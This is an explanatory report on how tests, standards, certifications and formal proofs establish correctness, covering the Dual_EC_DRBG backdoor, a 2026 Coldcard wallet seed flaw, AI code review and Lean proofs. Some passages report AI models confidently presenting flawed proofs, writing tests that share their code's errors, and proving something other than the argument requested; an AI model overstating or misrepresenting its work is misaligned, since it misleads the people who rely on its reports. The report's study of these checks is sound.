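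A source can also break after it leaves the laboratory, so SP 800-90B requires health tests that run while the device is in use. One of them raises an alarm when the same value appears C times in a row. If H is the claimed min-entropy per sample and the designer accepts a false alarm probability of about one in a million, then

C = 1 + 20/H, with 20/H rounded up

The alarm sounds after 21 identical bits in a row for a source that produces one bit per sample, and after 87 for a source like the 85% coin, which produces 0.23 bits per toss. This catches a source that has got stuck, but not an algorithm with a guessable seed, because the algorithm's output keeps changing.

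Germany's Federal Office for Information Security now publishes its own standard, AIS 31, together with a companion for algorithms as AIS 20/31. Version 3.0 appeared in 2024. For physical generators, the standard requires a *stochastic model*, a mathematical description of the source from which evaluators can derive a lower limit on its entropy. Statistical tests then check whether the device behaves as the model predicts. Developers also need tests for start-up, gradual deterioration and total failure.

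SP 800-22, NIST's statistical test suite, has a much smaller role in certification. The current version dates from 2010, and in 2022 NIST announced that it would revise the document, partly to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. A claim that a generator "passes the NIST tests" often refers to this suite, so it is not evidence that the generator meets the SP 800-90 standards.

### A standard with a possible back door

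Following a standard helps only if the standard is sound. The first version of SP 800-90, published in 2006, approved four algorithms. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that one can add together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is infeasible on a large curve. The algorithm has a secret state s and two public points, P and Q. At each step it computes

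output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(sP)

where x means the first coordinate of a point.

Suppose that the person who chose the two points knows a number d for which P = dQ. This person sees one output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, and so recovers the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the next state, which the person can use to compute all later output. The outputs that follow show which of the 65,536 guesses was right.

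Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. The standard listed P and Q without explaining where they came from. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and removed it from the standard's 2015 edition.

Nobody has published d for the standard's points, so outsiders can't prove that the NSA had it. Users still had no good reason to trust the algorithm, because they couldn't rule out a back door. Researchers had also found a slight bias in its output by 2006, but removing the bias would not have protected users from someone who knew d. A laboratory that checked a product against the standard would have confirmed only that the product contained the suspect algorithm.

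### The fault in Coldcard wallets

Coldcard, a hardware wallet made by the Canadian company Coinkite, keeps the secret keys that control a person's bitcoin off the internet. When an owner sets it up, it generates a random *wallet seed*, displays it as a list of words, and calculates all the wallet's keys from it. Anyone who works out the seed can spend the money without the device. According to the technical newsletter Bitcoin Optech (2026), Coldcard owners discovered on 30 July 2026 that someone had taken their funds the day before.

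The device's processor has a hardware generator that draws on physical noise, and Coinkite had written code to read it. But the firmware, the software built into the device, also included MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices. MicroPython has its own random number function, `rng_get`, with two versions: one reads the hardware generator, and the other runs Yasmarang, a simple algorithm not meant for generating secrets. The setting `MICROPY_HW_ENABLE_RNG` determines which version goes into the firmware.

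Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) explains that the company's programmer set this to 0, believing that would leave out both versions, since Coldcard had its own code. That value actually selected Yasmarang. The mistake did not affect wallet seeds at first, because the firmware generated them with Coinkite's hardware code.

In March 2021, Coinkite moved seed generation to a new library, libNgU, which got its random values by calling `rng_get`. A check in the library was supposed to stop the firmware from compiling if no hardware random number generator was available, but it tested only whether the setting for that generator existed, not whether it was on.

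| `MICROPY_HW_ENABLE_RNG` | The library's check | Source of `rng_get` values |
|---|---|---|
| Not defined | Stops the build | None |
| 0 (Coldcard) | Allows the build | Yasmarang |
| 1 | Allows the build | Hardware generator |

*Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*, an analysis published on 30 July by the payments company Block, reports that Coinkite's hardware code used different function names, so the only `rng_get` the build could find was MicroPython's. The build finished without an error, and from then on every new wallet seed came from Yasmarang.

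The pseudorandom number generator, Yasmarang, started from the processor's fixed identification number and some timer values. The library then combined Yasmarang's output with a second Yasmarang stream that started from constants in the public code. This didn't make the result any harder to predict, because anyone can reproduce the second stream.

The firmware checked its random values, but Yasmarang easily passes those checks. One tested for the same output twice in a row, and another required the 32 bytes of a new seed to contain at least five different values. The firmware then hashed the 32 bytes, which made them look statistically perfect. But a hash function gives one output for each input, so if the generator can produce only 2<sup>40</sup> different inputs, there are at most 2<sup>40</sup> possible seeds.

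Comparing the seeds of different owners would probably not have revealed the fault either. Coinkite's figures imply about 120,000 users. If each had one seed, drawn evenly from 2<sup>40</sup> possibilities, the chance that at least two matched would be about 0.7%. An uneven draw would make a match more likely. The weakness of Opus 4.6's passwords was visible within 50 conversations, but a generator can be far too weak to protect money without anyone ever seeing it repeat.

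### How weak were the seeds?

Coinkite was aiming for at least 128 bits of entropy. It estimates that seeds from the older models, Mk2 and Mk3, had about 40 bits and seeds from the later models, Mk4, Mk5 and Q, had about 72. The later models' seeds had more entropy because their firmware also mixed in values from two security chips.

At a rate of a million guesses per second, chosen only for illustration, trying every possibility would take:

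| Entropy | Time |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | 72 minutes |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 72 bits | 150 million years |
| 128 bits | 10<sup>25</sup> years |

Coinkite's 72-bit estimate is the more doubtful of its two. Block found that the firmware hashed the values from the security chips but kept only 32 bits of the result. Any further entropy has to come from the timers and similar details of the device's state. Block calculated upper limits of about 41 bits for the older models and 73 for the later ones, assuming that an attacker knows the identification number but none of the timer values, and that all timer values are independent and equally likely.

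Coinkite's estimates are close to these upper limits, but the timer values are related to each other and some may be much more likely than others, so the min-entropy could be considerably lower. An attacker who knew all the timer values would face at most 32 bits on a later model. As the table shows, searching 32 bits takes an hour, while searching 72 bits takes longer than humans have existed. Block had not fully tested its analysis on real devices when it published, and according to CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026), nobody has independently established the 72-bit figure.

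Coinkite advises owners of all affected models to move their money to a new seed, because updating the firmware repairs the generator but leaves the old seed as guessable as before. The main exception is for owners who added at least 50 private rolls of a fair die when they created the seed. Each roll contributes log<sub>2</sub> 6 bits, or about 2.58, so 50 rolls contribute 129 bits, regardless of the device's own generator.

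CoinLab reports that Galaxy Research, which traces bitcoin transactions, counted 1,778.84 stolen bitcoin from more than 8,600 addresses. Coinzeitung's *Fünf Jahre schwacher Zufall*, a German news report, puts their value in late November at about $104 million, while Fortune (2026) gave $116 million in early August. Coinkite connected loss reports to 242 customer accounts, around 0.2% of its estimated users. It expects the true number to be higher because it can count only reported losses.

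### Why at least 15 reviews missed it

Coinkite's final report, dated 23 November 2026, lists at least 15 independent reviews and research projects from 2021 to 2026 that missed the fault. According to Coinzeitung, the 15 covered hardware, firmware and tools for generating randomness, and two were paid product reviews. The source code was public throughout, and 54 developers contributed to it.

Coinkite concedes that many of the reviews were not full firmware audits, so not all 15 teams necessarily examined the faulty code, and the number can't be used as a miss rate. But some reviewers did look at the generator. Coinkite writes that earlier review confirmed that the hardware generator's code was present in the finished firmware. It was, and the firmware used it for some less important tasks, but the reviewers had not traced which generator the wallet seeds came from.

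Coinkite introduced another safeguard, *reproducible builds*, in version 4.0.0, the first version with the fault. They let outsiders rebuild the firmware from the public source and confirm that the result is identical to what Coinkite distributes. This protects against someone secretly inserting code, but it could not reveal this fault either, because the fault was in the public source and would be in both copies.

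A narrower test, counting reads of the hardware generator, would have caught the fault. Coinkite reports on Coldcard's security status page that an independent tester ran the repaired firmware on a real Mk4 and observed eight such reads during a request for a 32-byte seed. Each read supplies four bytes, so eight reads account for the whole seed. The same test on the faulty firmware should have found no hardware reads.

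Coinkite also changed the build so that it fails unless `rng_get` comes from the company's own hardware code and MicroPython's version is absent. In October, the security firm Keylabs confirmed the repair in the four firmware files it examined.

These checks establish where the seed comes from, but they don't show that the hardware generator is unpredictable. The status page describes its statements about the new firmware as "not a claim that finite checks prove arbitrary randomness". Current firmware therefore also requires owners to contribute randomness when they create a standard new seed, through die rolls, coin flips or the timing of key presses. For dice and coins, owners can use a separate program to verify offline that the device mixed in their contribution, without having to trust the hardware generator.

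### What part did AI play?

One of the reviews that missed the fault used an AI security tool. Coinzeitung reports that the review ran from May to June 2026 and produced 85 possible vulnerabilities, but not this one. Coinkite was probably referring to this review when it wrote, right after the thefts, that one of the best available models had found neither this bug nor anything serious.

The title of OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents, overstates the AI review's role. The fault enabled the theft, and it was already five years old when the AI tool reviewed the code. Coinkite might have warned its customers in time if the tool had found the fault, but it might also have done so if the earlier human reviewers had found it.

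Coinkite tried again after the thefts, and reports in *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* that Kimi K3, Claude Fable and Codex 5.6 also failed to find the fault in its code. This is informative because these were strong models in mid-2026. But the post doesn't give the prompts, the number of runs or how much of the code each model received. A model that saw only Coinkite's part of the firmware could not have found a fault that lay between two other components. Coinkite also benefits if the fault looks hard to find.

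Coinkite also wrote in its first account that it had to assume someone had used AI to review old versions of the firmware and stumbled on the fault. This is plausible because the code had been public for years, and the thefts came in the same year that AI systems were finding decades-old flaws in OpenSSL. But a person could have found the fault by reading the code, or could have known about it for years and waited. According to CoinLab, the November report describes the thieves and the way they found the fault as unknown, and offers no evidence that they used AI.

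Three leading models missed the fault when Coinkite tried them, which weakens the suggestion somewhat but doesn't refute it. The thieves could have run a model hundreds of times, or asked it specifically where wallet seeds come from, which is much easier than finding anything wrong in a large body of code.

The same consideration applies to any claim that a model can now find the fault, because a prompt that mentions random numbers gives away most of the answer, and a model with web access, or one trained after July 2026, may have read the published explanations. Hints help people too. Block and others found the cause on 30 July, the day they noticed reports of stolen funds, but reviewers without that clue had missed it for five years.

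A fair test would use models trained before the disclosure and without web access. It would give them the complete source, its build settings and a neutral request for a security review. It would also count false alarms, because a real fault among 85 or more reports helps only if someone recognises it. Coinkite recommends that other companies test AI reviewers on the boundaries between components. A company could do this by planting a similar fault in its own code, so that the models could not find the answer in published material.

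### Would certification have caught it?

Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the rival wallet maker Ledger, argues for certified generators in *The Coldcard Incident* (2026). He emphasises that Ledger's wallets take their seeds from a certified hardware generator inside a security chip. Such certification requires evidence about the physical source, and testing the output cannot replace that evidence.

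However, Coldcard's hardware generator did not fail. The firmware never called it when making a seed, so a certificate for the generator would have been accurate but would have made no difference. The value of certification therefore depends on what the evaluators examine. An evaluator who traced a wallet seed back to its origin would have rejected the design, because Yasmarang is not a NIST-approved algorithm and had no physical source behind it that could meet SP 800-90B.

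It is less clear that an evaluator would have done this. Evaluators rely heavily on the developer's documents, and Coinkite's programmer writes that he didn't know Yasmarang was in the code. His documents would have described the hardware generator, and he would have supplied raw samples from it, which might well have passed. This resembles the cases in which agents wrote tests that shared the mistakes in their code. Whether the evaluators found the fault would have depended on whether they checked the finished firmware independently, and that depends on the scope of the certification. (Certification of a complete cryptographic module covers more than certification of its generator.)

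Certified devices have also produced weak keys. In 2013, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues broke 184 of more than two million encryption keys from Taiwan's national smart cards. The cards had hardware random number generators and were advertised as having passed a US government certification for cryptographic products. Some of the keys shared a secret prime factor with another card's key, which would practically never happen with a working generator.

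Trezor, another rival wallet maker, argues that security can't rely on certifications or on users doing everything perfectly. Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument, but their positions can be reconciled. Evaluators can establish that a physical source of randomness is good, which an owner can't do at home. But a certificate protects a wallet seed only if someone has also confirmed that the firmware version the owner is running generates the seed from that source.

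## What do tests, proofs and certified standards establish that a model's word does not?

A test, a static analysis, a proof or a certificate for a random number generator establishes something definite, which a model's statement alone does not. But it does so only for certain inputs, properties or versions, and people often assume that a pass covers more.

### Tests and fuzzing

A passing test shows that one version of a program gave the expected output for one input. Anyone can repeat it, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the program. To conclude anything about other inputs, testers need an assumption about how they chose the ones they tried. Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use, and testers draw n inputs at random from the same mix. The chance that all of them pass is

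(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If a program fails on a fraction p of uses, the chance that it passes n independent tests drawn from real use is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 passes in a row, testers can be 95% confident that the program fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

That estimate is useful for a payroll program but not against an attacker, who searches for failing inputs instead of drawing them at random. It also assumes that the expected outputs are right. That assumption failed when Hamdi and colleagues' agents built the same error into their code and their tests.

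*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Many memory errors don't cause a crash by themselves. If a C program writes one byte past the end of a 16-byte block, the byte may land in unused space and the output may still be right. Programmers therefore combine fuzzing with a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer, which surrounds each block with forbidden zones and adds a check to the program's memory accesses. The program then stops at the faulty write, and anyone can rerun it on the same input to confirm the error.

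If a fuzzer finds nothing, that is much weaker evidence. Suppose a flaw lies behind a check for one particular 4-byte value. At 10,000 random inputs per second, a fuzzer would need about five days on average to hit that value, and about 58 million years if it were 8 bytes long. Modern fuzzers do better by keeping any input that reaches new code, so they can find the bytes separately if the program compares them one at a time. This doesn't work if the program compares a hash of the value, because a near miss then looks like any other failure. AddressSanitizer also misses a write that jumps over the forbidden zone into another block in use, and a fuzzer that looks only for crashes won't notice a wrong answer or a reused nonce.

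Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, makes the same point about AI systems that test a company's code by attacking it. The most valuable flaws often lie behind a long chain of unlikely conditions, so with a fixed budget "'not found' often just means 'not reached'". An adversary with a better model or more computing power may reach them, and code that withstands this year's models may not withstand next year's. This is a position paper without new measurements, and its argument also applies to human testers. But the argument is consistent with what happened in OpenSSL, where AISLE's system found flaws that earlier testing had missed.

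### Static analysis

A static analyser can consider all inputs at once because it does not run the program. However, the mathematician Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no algorithm can correctly answer any non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. An analyser's designers therefore have to choose which errors to tolerate.

An analyser is *sound* for a type of fault if it never misses one, but sound analysers usually raise false alarms. For example, suppose x lies between 1 and 10, and a program divides by x − x + 1. An analyser that tracks only the range of each value calculates that x − x lies between −9 and 9, so the divisor lies between −8 and 10. It warns of a possible division by zero, although the divisor is always 1. But when the calculated range excludes zero, the programmer can rule out this fault for every input, provided that the analyser has no bugs and describes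 the programming language correctly.

Many popular tools, including CodeQL, aren't sound in this sense. They check for known patterns, and their designers accept some misses to keep the number of warnings manageable. A clean report from such a tool means that none of its rules matched the code, as when no rule matched either critical flaw in Elsayed and colleagues' encryption programs.

### Known answers and FIPS 140-3

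The output of a cryptographic algorithm is unusually easy to check. In a *known-answer test*, a tester runs the program on a published input and compares the result with the published output. The hash function SHA-256, for instance, must turn the text "abc" into a string that begins with ba7816bf. Hash functions and ciphers mix their input so thoroughly that almost any slip in the main calculation changes about half of the output bits, so a handful of tests will expose it. Livshits describes an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote a version of SHA-1, an older hash function, that compiled but returned wrong values. One known-answer test would have revealed the error, regardless of the model's own verdict.

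These tests can miss errors that only rare inputs trigger. A program that multiplies very large numbers might mishandle a carry that arises for only one input in 2<sup>64</sup>. A million random tests would have about one chance in 18 trillion of triggering the error. In 2022 the cryptographer Nicky Mouha disclosed a memory overflow, dating from 2011, in code published by the designers of the hash function SHA-3. The code gave the right answers on the standard test inputs, but an attacker could trigger the overflow with an input of about 4 gigabytes.

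FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption and related tasks. An accredited laboratory tests a module's algorithms against known answers and examines its design and its handling of keys. The module must also run known-answer tests on its own algorithms before it uses them. NIST and its Canadian counterpart then issue a certificate, and US federal agencies must use certified modules to encrypt sensitive information. The certificate shows that an outside laboratory, which could lose its accreditation, examined a named version against public requirements.

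A FIPS certificate covers only the cryptographic module, not the software around it. A certified module can still encrypt with an easily guessed key. The most serious of the twelve OpenSSL flaws that AISLE found was in code that reads messages, outside the certified part of the library. Certification is also slow. Fixing a bug changes the module, so customers may have to choose for months between the certified version and the fixed one.

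### How a small checker can accept a proof from an untrusted model

Lean is a *proof assistant*, which combines a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs with a program that checks them. Each step in a formal proof is small enough for the program to confirm by a fixed rule, such as the rule that if A is true and A implies B, then B is true. Checking the proof therefore doesn't require judging whether the argument is plausible or its author is competent.

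Every proof in Lean has to pass a check by the *kernel*, a small part of the software. Much larger programs search for proofs, and language models now write them, but if a model makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the proof, so no false theorem results. Users therefore need to trust only the kernel, the logical rules it applies and the computer that runs it. Other programmers have written separate checkers for Lean proofs, which makes a bug in the kernel less likely to go unnoticed.

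The advantage of a proof checker's kernel over a fallible reviewer grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a model submits 100 wrong proofs to a reviewer who accepts 5% of wrong proofs. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one wrong proof gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99%. A correct kernel accepts none of them, however many the model submits.

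According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running account of mathematics and AI, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents had taken 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines of code. Nobody could read that much code, but nobody needs to, because Lean's kernel checks the proof. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. People only have to confirm that the formal statement means this and that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, which Lean can list.

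A proof about software applies to a mathematical description of the program, which may differ from the real system. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah generated random programs to test C compilers, which translate C into machine instructions. Every compiler they tested mistranslated some programs, including CompCert, which has a formal proof covering most of its translation steps. But CompCert's errors were in the parts the proof didn't cover. The researchers found none in the proven part after about six years of processor time.

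### A sorting program that returns an empty list

A kernel can't tell whether a theorem is the one the user wanted. Suppose a developer asks a model for a sorting program with a proof, and the model also writes the specification. It requires the output y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>m</sub> to be in order:

y<sub>1</sub> ≤ y<sub>2</sub> ≤ … ≤ y<sub>m</sub>

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no neighbours in the wrong order. The proof would be very short, and the kernel would be right to accept it. Stronger requirements rule out more wrong answers, as with the input 3, 1, 3:

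| Requirement on the output | A wrong output that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| In order | the empty list |
| In order, and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, and containing the same values, ignoring repeats | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, and containing each value exactly as often as the input does | none |

Even the last requirement allows some useless programs. A program that runs forever never returns a wrong output, so the proof must also show that the program stops. A program that tries each arrangement until it finds one in order does stop, but for 20 different items it may try more than two quintillion arrangements.

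A developer can test a specification by writing deliberately bad programs and seeing whether it rejects them. Livshits doubts that many developers will do this. He describes Astrogator, a system that compares a model's code with a short formal query the user has approved. On 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, it verified 83% of the correct ones and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. Somebody still has to deal with the cases it can't settle, and Livshits argues that developers who routinely accept whatever a coding agent proposes will be the weakest part of the process.

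He would prefer to enforce security rules while the model writes code, for example by inserting a bounds check at every array access. Such a rule can prevent a whole class of memory errors without anyone reading a specification, but it would not stop the sorting program from returning an empty list.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for only some of the results and warned that the others might contain errors.

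Quanta Magazine reported that about a third of the results had formal proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published in late November, cites the project's repository and gives a figure of about 42% for the main results. The figures may differ because OpenAI kept adding formal proofs, or because Infobae's covers only the main results.

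The first errors appeared within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI also revised another 14, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The three withdrawn results presumably had no Lean proof, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step, and OpenAI could have kept any theorem that had a valid proof by another route. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but few people can have read many of the manuscripts by then, so this figure isn't an error rate.

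Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the more than half that lack Lean proofs, where he expects some errors, possibly serious ones. A specialist needs to read each result that lacks a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven notable, and only one of those had a formal proof.

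Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first, given mathematicians' scepticism about AI. The company had done better in August, when it published ten results from its Astra model. OpenAI said the model had formalised the argument for each result in Lean, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

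An earlier experiment shows that a model can be confident in a proof that fails expert review. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems with no published solutions. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own trials, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI also entered attempts by an internal model and, after consulting experts, believed that six were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. The model behind the October manuscripts was newer and probably much stronger, so the two-in-ten result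 is not an estimate of how many of those manuscripts are correct.

A claim deserves even less trust when outsiders cannot read the proof. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Until they release it, other mathematicians cannot check it.

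### When the formal proof isn't the written one

Even with a Lean proof, the accompanying paper can be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a small example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup> and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, as the value x = 0 shows: p(0) is 1, but the product is −1. Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)<sup>2</sup>(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. The theorem is true, but somebody who took the accepted code as confirmation of the original argument would be mistaken.

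They found similar differences in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's result is that a solution of the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. One lemma (an intermediate result) in the paper bounds the size of a function and its derivatives up to order m, using the derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The corresponding Lean theorem uses derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker and doesn't establish the written lemma. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

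Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times says the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. That would explain the mismatch, but the written proof would still need the same review as any other. A mathematician who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 can't rely on the Lean code.

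Bastounis and colleagues also argue that because ordinary mathematical language is ambiguous, translating it faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a method that works for every text, but it doesn't rule out carefully comparing one paper with its code. *Unit* (2026), a paper about a proof checker, suggests making that comparison easier by matching each lemma or step of a detailed written proof to a named piece of the formal proof. It acknowledges that even a complete match would not prove that the two arguments are the same.

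A textbook contains hundreds of definitions and theorems, and a model can mistranslate any of them into something that Lean accepts, so inspecting the statements takes much longer for a book than for a single theorem. Quanta Magazine reports that Meta claimed in May 2026 to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the work was full of errors. Larger formalisations published by the company Axiom Math in November satisfied independent experts, so translation quality seems to have improved quickly.

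### What models do with results from running code

Most software has no formal proof, and a coding agent usually checks its program by running it. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained an open 32-billion-parameter model to do this systematically. The model writes a program, then writes tests with expected outputs. A Python interpreter runs the tests, and the model revises its work based on the results.

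During training, the tests were scored by the share that a known correct solution passed. That score alone would reward trivial tests, so the model also got credit for tests if its next version of the program was better.

On LiveCodeBench, the trained model's success rate rose from 36.9% on the first attempt to 42.4% after up to 19 rounds of writing and testing, although it had practised with at most three. A model with ordinary training and a single attempt scored 36.5%, so nearly all of the gain seems to have come from the later rounds. The revisions fixed 10.6% of the programs that were wrong at first and broke only 0.2% of those that were right. (These shares imply a gain of 6.6 points instead of 5.5, so the figures don't quite fit together.)

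Comments from another model helped less. When separate critic models commented on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's code, its success rate rose from 30.5% to between 32.1% and 33.4%. The comparison is only rough because ReVeal used a different model.

Running the code reliably shows what the program returned, but not what it should have returned. Jin and colleagues could discard invalid tests during training because they had correct solutions. In ordinary use no correct solution is available, and ReVeal treats all the model's tests as valid, including any based on a misreading of the task. Cuadron and Gupta avoided this problem in their later experiment by using hidden tests for the feedback.

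The form of the feedback can also matter. Livshits summarises an experiment by Yan and colleagues in which models tried to repair vulnerable code after receiving CodeQL's warnings. Models that were good at following instructions did better when given GPT-4o's explanations of the warnings. But the repairs were inconsistent and sometimes introduced new problems, so a developer would have to rerun the analyser and the functional tests after each one.

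### Grading a check by its independence from the model

ReVeal's results are only partly independent of the model, because an interpreter runs the program but the model chooses the expected outputs. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes a scale for such differences, with levels that depend on where the condition for passing comes from and what a pass guarantees.

| Level | Source of the condition | What a pass guarantees |
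|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model itself or a similar model | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the task or code | The work matches the rule |
| L2 | An independent source of truth, such as a measurement | The proposed answer is right |
| L3 | A property that a formal method can decide | No case of that property is missing |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | No case in the domain is missing |
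| L5 | Any property at all | Impossible in general |

L2 checks confirm an answer, while L3 checks confirm that nothing is missing. If a model solves x<sup>2</sup> = 5x − 6 and answers 2, substituting 2 into the equation confirms that it is a solution but doesn't reveal that 3 is also one, however carefully the substitution is done. Similarly, better fuzzing finds more memory errors but can't show that none remain, while a sound static analyser can.

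Yin places a second language model at L0 because its errors may be correlated with the first one's. That ranking fairly describes what the second model guarantees, but not how informative its judgments can be. A random guess would also rank as L0, though it would be much less useful to a programmer than a judge like GPT-4o, which caught most of the vulnerable programs in the *CIPHER* validation sample.

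A single level also can't describe a system with several parts. Yin reviews a system that checks a model's reasoning in Lean, and rates it L4 for the proofs but L0 for the statements being proved, because a model wrote those statements. The empty-list program would get the same split rating, and its user should worry about the lower level. In one of Yin's own trials, a checker passed all 42 test cases but failed in use because the model had given it the wrong subproblems.

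The proposal is a mainly conceptual preprint by one author. Yin assessed 11 of the 17 surveyed papers only from their abstracts, and reports that adding verification did not improve accuracy in the mathematics and code trials. The scale is more useful as a reminder to ask who wrote the specification than as a measurement.

### Official guidance on AI-written code

Official guidance doesn't set a lower standard for AI-written code. NIST's SP 800-218A (2024), which covers secure development of AI models, treats source code written by people and by AI the same, because NIST assumes that developers should check all code for vulnerabilities before using it. Also in 2024, the French and German cybersecurity agencies jointly advised developers to check code generated by AI coding assistants and warned that the assistants don't replace experienced programmers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre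 led international guidelines on secure AI development in 2023, but those deal mainly with building AI systems, not with the code such systems write.

All three documents predate the coding agents of 2026, which can change thousands of lines in a day. None of the documents establishes how many people it would take to check that much code.

### What models add and what standards add

People who want to hand more of this work to models can point to faults that older methods missed, such as those AISLE found in OpenSSL. Axiom reports finding 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine, the errors were minor and correctable, but human referees had presumably overlooked them. As in the OpenLibrary case, a model can also find project-specific faults that a general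 rule for memory errors or unsafe queries wouldn't detect.

Models can also work quickly. By November, Anthropic said it could repeat the Fermat formalisation in 30 hours. A FIPS certificate can take more than a year and covers only cryptographic modules. Most software has no comparable standard. A model's review is probably much better than nothing for a small company that would otherwise have no security review.

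A published standard gives everyone the same requirements, and another laboratory can repeat the tests on the same version. A model's verdict can change when somebody asks again, as some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts did between Jin and Chen's runs. Livshits cites a warning by Sallou and colleagues that companies update closed models without documenting the changes, so a buyer may be unable to reproduce last year's review. If a certified product fails, investigators can find out which laboratory tested which version and what the laboratory was supposed to check.

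Some of the best results for models came from combining their work with outside checks. Mathematicians accepted the Fermat formalisation because Lean's kernel checked it and the theorem was short enough for people to read. OpenSSL's maintainers confirmed AISLE's discoveries before announcing them.
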